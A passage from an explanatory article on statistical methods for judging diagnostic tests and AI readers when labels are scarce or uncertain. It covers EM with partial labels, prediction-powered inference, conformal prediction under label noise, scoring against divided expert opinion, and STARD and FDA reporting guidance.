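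But a few labels can't correct the errors that a wrong assumption causes in EM if the unlabelled patients greatly outnumber the labelled ones. In the earlier example, source A was right about all eight patients, while B and C made the same two mistakes. If we scale this example up to 800 patients and label 40 of them at random, A is right about all 40, and B and C are each wrong about roughly ten. EM still estimates that B and C are right 99% of the time and A 76%, because the other 760 patients contribute far more to the counts. It would continue to favour this answer until about half of the patients had labels.

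Counting in the labelled group gives the right accuracies. It also shows that B and C each made ten mistakes, on the same ten patients. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only about 2.5 patients on average.

In *SLiMFast*, Joglekar, Rekatsinas and colleagues (2015) studied this choice between learning from labels alone and running EM with the labels fixed. They worked on data fusion, where databases or websites contradict each other about facts. Their model estimated each source's accuracy partly from its characteristics, such as a website's traffic or a scientific article's citation count. The table shows the share of facts each approach got right.

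| Data | 1% labelled, labels only | 1% labelled, EM | 20% labelled, labels only | 20% labelled, EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading volumes | 91.4% | 84.8% | 92.2% | 88.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 92.6% | 91.2% | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Demonstrations in Africa | 74.4% | 79.3% | 92.1% | 90.0% |
| Links between genes and diseases | 52.2% | 58.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |

Using labels alone worked better than EM for stock volumes, where the average source was right less than half the time and 1% of the data was only nine facts. EM worked better for the gene data, where most sources reported on a single fact, so labels gave little information about any one source.

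Joglekar and colleagues built a rule for choosing between labelled and unlabelled data, and it was right in 19 of 20 comparisons. If ten sources are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them is right about 85% of the time. By their calculation, an unlabelled fact in that case carries 39% as much information as a labelled one. The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, so it would overestimate how much information the unlabelled patients provide in the example of B and C.

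Their results also show that a method can use labels and still combine sources badly. One method measured each source's accuracy on the labelled facts, then multiplied the evidence as if errors were independent. With 20% of the data labelled, it scored 96.7% on the tweets, whose annotators worked separately, and beat every other method. But it scored 50.3% on the demonstrations, which were reported by news sites that make related mistakes.

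*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes a method for combining the verdicts of a panel of AI judges. The method uses a small labelled set to correct the remaining errors and recalibrate the probabilities. It can then use separate labelled cases to turn those probabilities into prediction sets.

### Prediction-powered inference

If the question is about a population, such as how common a disease is, a few labels can correct the average of many AI readings directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this in three steps:

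1. Average the AI's output *f* over the *N* unlabelled patients.
2. On the *n* labelled patients, average the error, which is the output minus the true state *Y*.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

estimate = mean of f (unlabelled) − mean of (f − Y) (labelled)

The two averages come from different patients, so their variances add, and the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √( variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N )

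The method assumes nothing about how accurate the AI is or how its errors arise. The output *f* could also be the probability of disease that a latent class model assigns to each patient. The second step would then measure how much the model overestimates this probability on average.

Suppose the AI reader from the running example flags 3,300 of 10,000 unlabelled patients. Another 500 randomly chosen patients have labels. Of these, 92 are ill, and the reader flags 78 of them. It also flags 84 of the 408 healthy ones. The reader therefore flags 32.4% of the labelled patients, while 18.4% are ill, so it overestimates the share of ill patients there by 14 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 33% it flags among the unlabelled patients gives a corrected estimate of 19%.

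| Method | Estimated prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI readings alone | 33.0% | 32.1% to 33.9% |
| 500 labels alone | 18.4% | 15.0% to 21.8% |
| Prediction-powered | 19.0% | 15.2% to 22.8% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 18.7% | 15.7% to 21.6% |

The correction removes the bias, but the interval is wider than the one from the labels alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), when labelled patients are a small share of the total, the method gives a narrower interval than labels alone only if the variance of *f* is less than twice its covariance with *Y*. For this reader, the variance is about 0.22 and twice the covariance is about 0.21, so the condition is narrowly missed. If the reader were right about 95% of both ill and healthy people, the margin of error would be about 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 for labels alone.

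The last row uses a later variant called PPI++, which multiplies the AI's contribution by a number between 0 and 1, here 0.42, chosen to minimise the variance. In large samples it does no worse than using the labels alone, but in small samples it can. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that PPI++ improves on the labels alone only if the AI's output correlates with the truth by more than 1/√(n − 2). With 27 labelled patients, that threshold is 0.2.

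The method helps little when a disease is rare. At the 1.1% prevalence that the better model estimated in KwaZulu-Natal, and with the newer chest X-ray software's estimated accuracy, the untuned interval would be more than three times as wide as the one from labels alone. Tuning would make it about as wide as the labels-only interval, with a variance 3% lower.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) rearranges these formulas to calculate how many labels a study needs. Estimating a prevalence of 20% to within 3 percentage points takes about 683 labels without AI. Applying the running example's reader to a very large unlabelled group would reduce that to about 474.

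All of this requires the labelled patients to be a random sample of the same population, or the analyst to know how the chance of being labelled depended on recorded data. If doctors choose whom to label for unrecorded reasons, Song and colleagues show that every method gives biased answers, including one that uses only the labels. The AI must also have been trained on other patients. In their analysis of house prices, reusing the training data made the intervals too narrow because the model's errors looked smaller than they were.

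### Split conformal prediction

Prediction-powered inference says nothing about one patient. *Conformal prediction* does produce something for each patient, a set of diagnoses, with a guarantee that holds even if the model behind it is wrong. The common version, *split* conformal prediction, sets aside labelled patients whom the model has not learned from:

1. Score each labelled patient as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
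2. For 90% coverage with *n* labelled patients, find the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 99 patients this is the 90th.
3. For a new patient, return every diagnosis whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is at or below that threshold.

The set then contains the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%, provided the new patient is *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, meaning that any order of the 100 patients is equally probable. This is because the new patient's score then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest.

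In the running example, suppose the 90th lowest score is 0.43. It belongs to an ill patient with the symptom, a positive home test and a negative AI reading, to whom the model gave a 57% probability of disease. For the example patient, "healthy" scores 0.40 and "ill" scores 0.60, so the set is just "healthy". The guarantee holds, but it averages over everyone, and the ill fare much worse than the healthy. An alternative is to set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, using only the labelled patients who have it. The table compares the threshold of 0.43 with separate thresholds based on many labels:

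| | One threshold | A threshold for each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients whose set includes "ill" | 65.8% | 95.5% |
| Healthy patients whose set includes "healthy" | 97.8% | 92.1% |
| Patients whose set contains both | 0% | 16% |
| Example patient's set | healthy | ill |

Two methods give opposite diagnoses for the example patient, although both meet their coverage guarantees. About 15% of ill people have these results, so a method that must cover 90% of ill people has to include "ill" in its set. Only 6% of healthy people have them, so the same method can leave out "healthy" and still meet its guarantee. Neither method's set means that the diagnosis in it is 90% probable for this patient.

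With a single threshold, coverage also depends on what share of a clinic's patients are ill. The same threshold would cover about 82% of patients in a clinic where half are ill, because those patients are not exchangeable with the labelled ones.

The guarantee is also an average over all the labelled sets a hospital might have drawn, although the hospital will usually draw one and keep using it, as Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They classified nine types of tissue in colon slides with a 90% coverage target. When each labelled set had only ten images, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%.

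With ten cases, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. It falls short of 85% coverage whenever all ten come from the lowest 85% of scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 200 cases, the probability of falling short is under 2%. With fewer than nine cases, every set contains every diagnosis.

### When the labels are uncertain too

In medicine, experts often supply the labels, and the effect on coverage depends on how they err. Random mistakes make the sets too large. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the model seems to miss some patients it got right, and in the running example the threshold of 0.43 appears to cover 87% instead of the real 91%. An analyst who raises the threshold until the apparent coverage reaches 90% ends up at 0.60, where the real coverage is 95% and the example patient's set becomes "ill or healthy". *Efficient Conformal Prediction for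 Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) addresses the same problem for predicted measurements.

Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, correct for this. If a share ε of the labels has been replaced by a diagnosis drawn at random from all the possible ones, then

true coverage = (apparent coverage − ε × coverage of random labels) / (1 − ε)

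The coverage of random labels is the average set size divided by the number of possible diagnoses. If 5% of labels in yes/no cases are wrong, ε, the share of labels replaced at random, is 10%, because half of the random replacements are correct by chance. At the threshold of 0.43, every set has one diagnosis, so the coverage of random labels is 0.5 and the corrected coverage is (0.873 − 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.9 = 0.914. The correction makes this estimate less certain. To guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence from 1,000 such labels, the analyst would have to aim for about 96%, although Penso and colleagues found this margin larger than necessary in practice. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) presents two methods for the same problem.

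The formula requires the noise level to be known or estimated. It also assumes that label errors do not depend on the image once the true diagnosis is fixed. This is conditional independence again, now between the labeller and the model. If an old scar leads the radiologist and the software to the same wrong diagnosis, the label will match the software's mistake, and the correction will not account for it.

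Calibrating on majority votes can make the prediction sets too small. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues studied photographs of skin conditions on which dermatologists often disagreed (*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, 2023). When three of five experts favour one condition, the majority label records it as certain and discards the other two opinions. Sets calibrated on such labels for 72% coverage fell about 10 percentage points short when the researchers scored them against the experts' full range of opinions.

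Their remedy, *Monte Carlo conformal prediction*, draws several labels for each case in proportion to the experts' opinions, so about 60% of the draws for this case would be the favoured condition. Repeated draws for one patient are no longer exchangeable with a new patient's single diagnosis, which weakens the theoretical guarantee. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that guaranteed coverage for a 90% target then drops to 80%.

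The remedy also depends on experts disagreeing when they are unsure. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) found that annotators tended to label faint galaxies the same way out of habit. Their near-unanimous labels hid the ambiguity and weakened the method's statistical validity. The paper suggests asking annotators for a confidence score with each label, which would be just as easy in a clinic.

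### Scoring medical AI against uncertain labels

Uncertain labels also distort comparisons between doctors and AI. Elangovan and colleagues explain this with a coin toss. If 60% of experts would choose the majority's answer for a case, another expert will match it about 60% of the time, however skilled that expert is. The expert's chance of matching at least 80 answers in 100 such cases is about one in 60,000. Someone guessing at random on yes/no cases would match about 50, so the test hardly separates experts from guessers.

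For this reason they recommend reporting scores separately by how much the experts agreed. They compared how well radiologists and AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 (both since superseded), spotted devices such as tubes and pacemakers on chest X-rays. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that were right. On the images where the labelling radiologists agreed most, the other radiologists scored 0.98 and those two models scored more than 22 points lower. Where agreement was lowest, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models, at about 0.76, seemed slightly better. A single pooled score would have hidden how far the models trailed on the images with the most agreement.

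A rare finding lowers the scores further. If 1% of images show it, an expert who matches the majority 90% of the time will find nine of the ten cases in 1,000 images and report the finding in 99 images where the majority does not, so only 8% of the expert's positives will count as right.

Separating the scores this way assumes that agreement among the experts means certainty, so cases where every expert makes the same mistake go into the most trusted group.

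### What reporting standards and regulators ask for

STARD is the general standard for reporting studies that compare a diagnostic test with a reference standard. The current version is STARD 2015 v1.1, which more than 300 journals endorse, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*. For studies without a reference standard, EQUATOR Network's *STARD-BLCM* lists a separate 2017 guideline for Bayesian latent class models.

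STARD-BLCM, an adaptation of the general checklist, asks researchers to report and justify the priors used in the main and sensitivity analyses, which matters most when the data can't identify the parameters. A review of earlier studies that used latent class models to estimate test accuracy showed the need for such a checklist, because 28% of them gave no evidence of checking the assumptions or the fit. Following the checklist lets readers see a study's assumptions but doesn't ensure that they are correct.

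The US Food and Drug Administration is more cautious in its 2007 guidance on reporting results from studies of diagnostic tests. The agency recommends that a company use a reference standard if one exists, on as many patients as is practical, and correct for any selection in which patients receive it. If none exists, the company should consider whether experts can construct one. If they can't, it should compare the new test with another test and avoid the words "sensitivity" and "specificity".

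The guidance instead recommends the terms *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement*, which don't imply anything about disease. The 71% and 75% that the AI reader scored against the home test in the first section would be reported under these terms. The figures change to 38% and 92% when the home test is compared against the AI reader.

The guidance also warns against *discrepant resolution*, in which researchers run a third test only on the patients whose first two results disagree, then recalculate the agreement. The home test and the AI reader agree on 74% of patients. If a coin toss decided the other 26% and matched the AI reader half the time, the AI reader's agreement with the "resolved" diagnosis would rise to 87%, even though the coin toss added no information about anyone's health.
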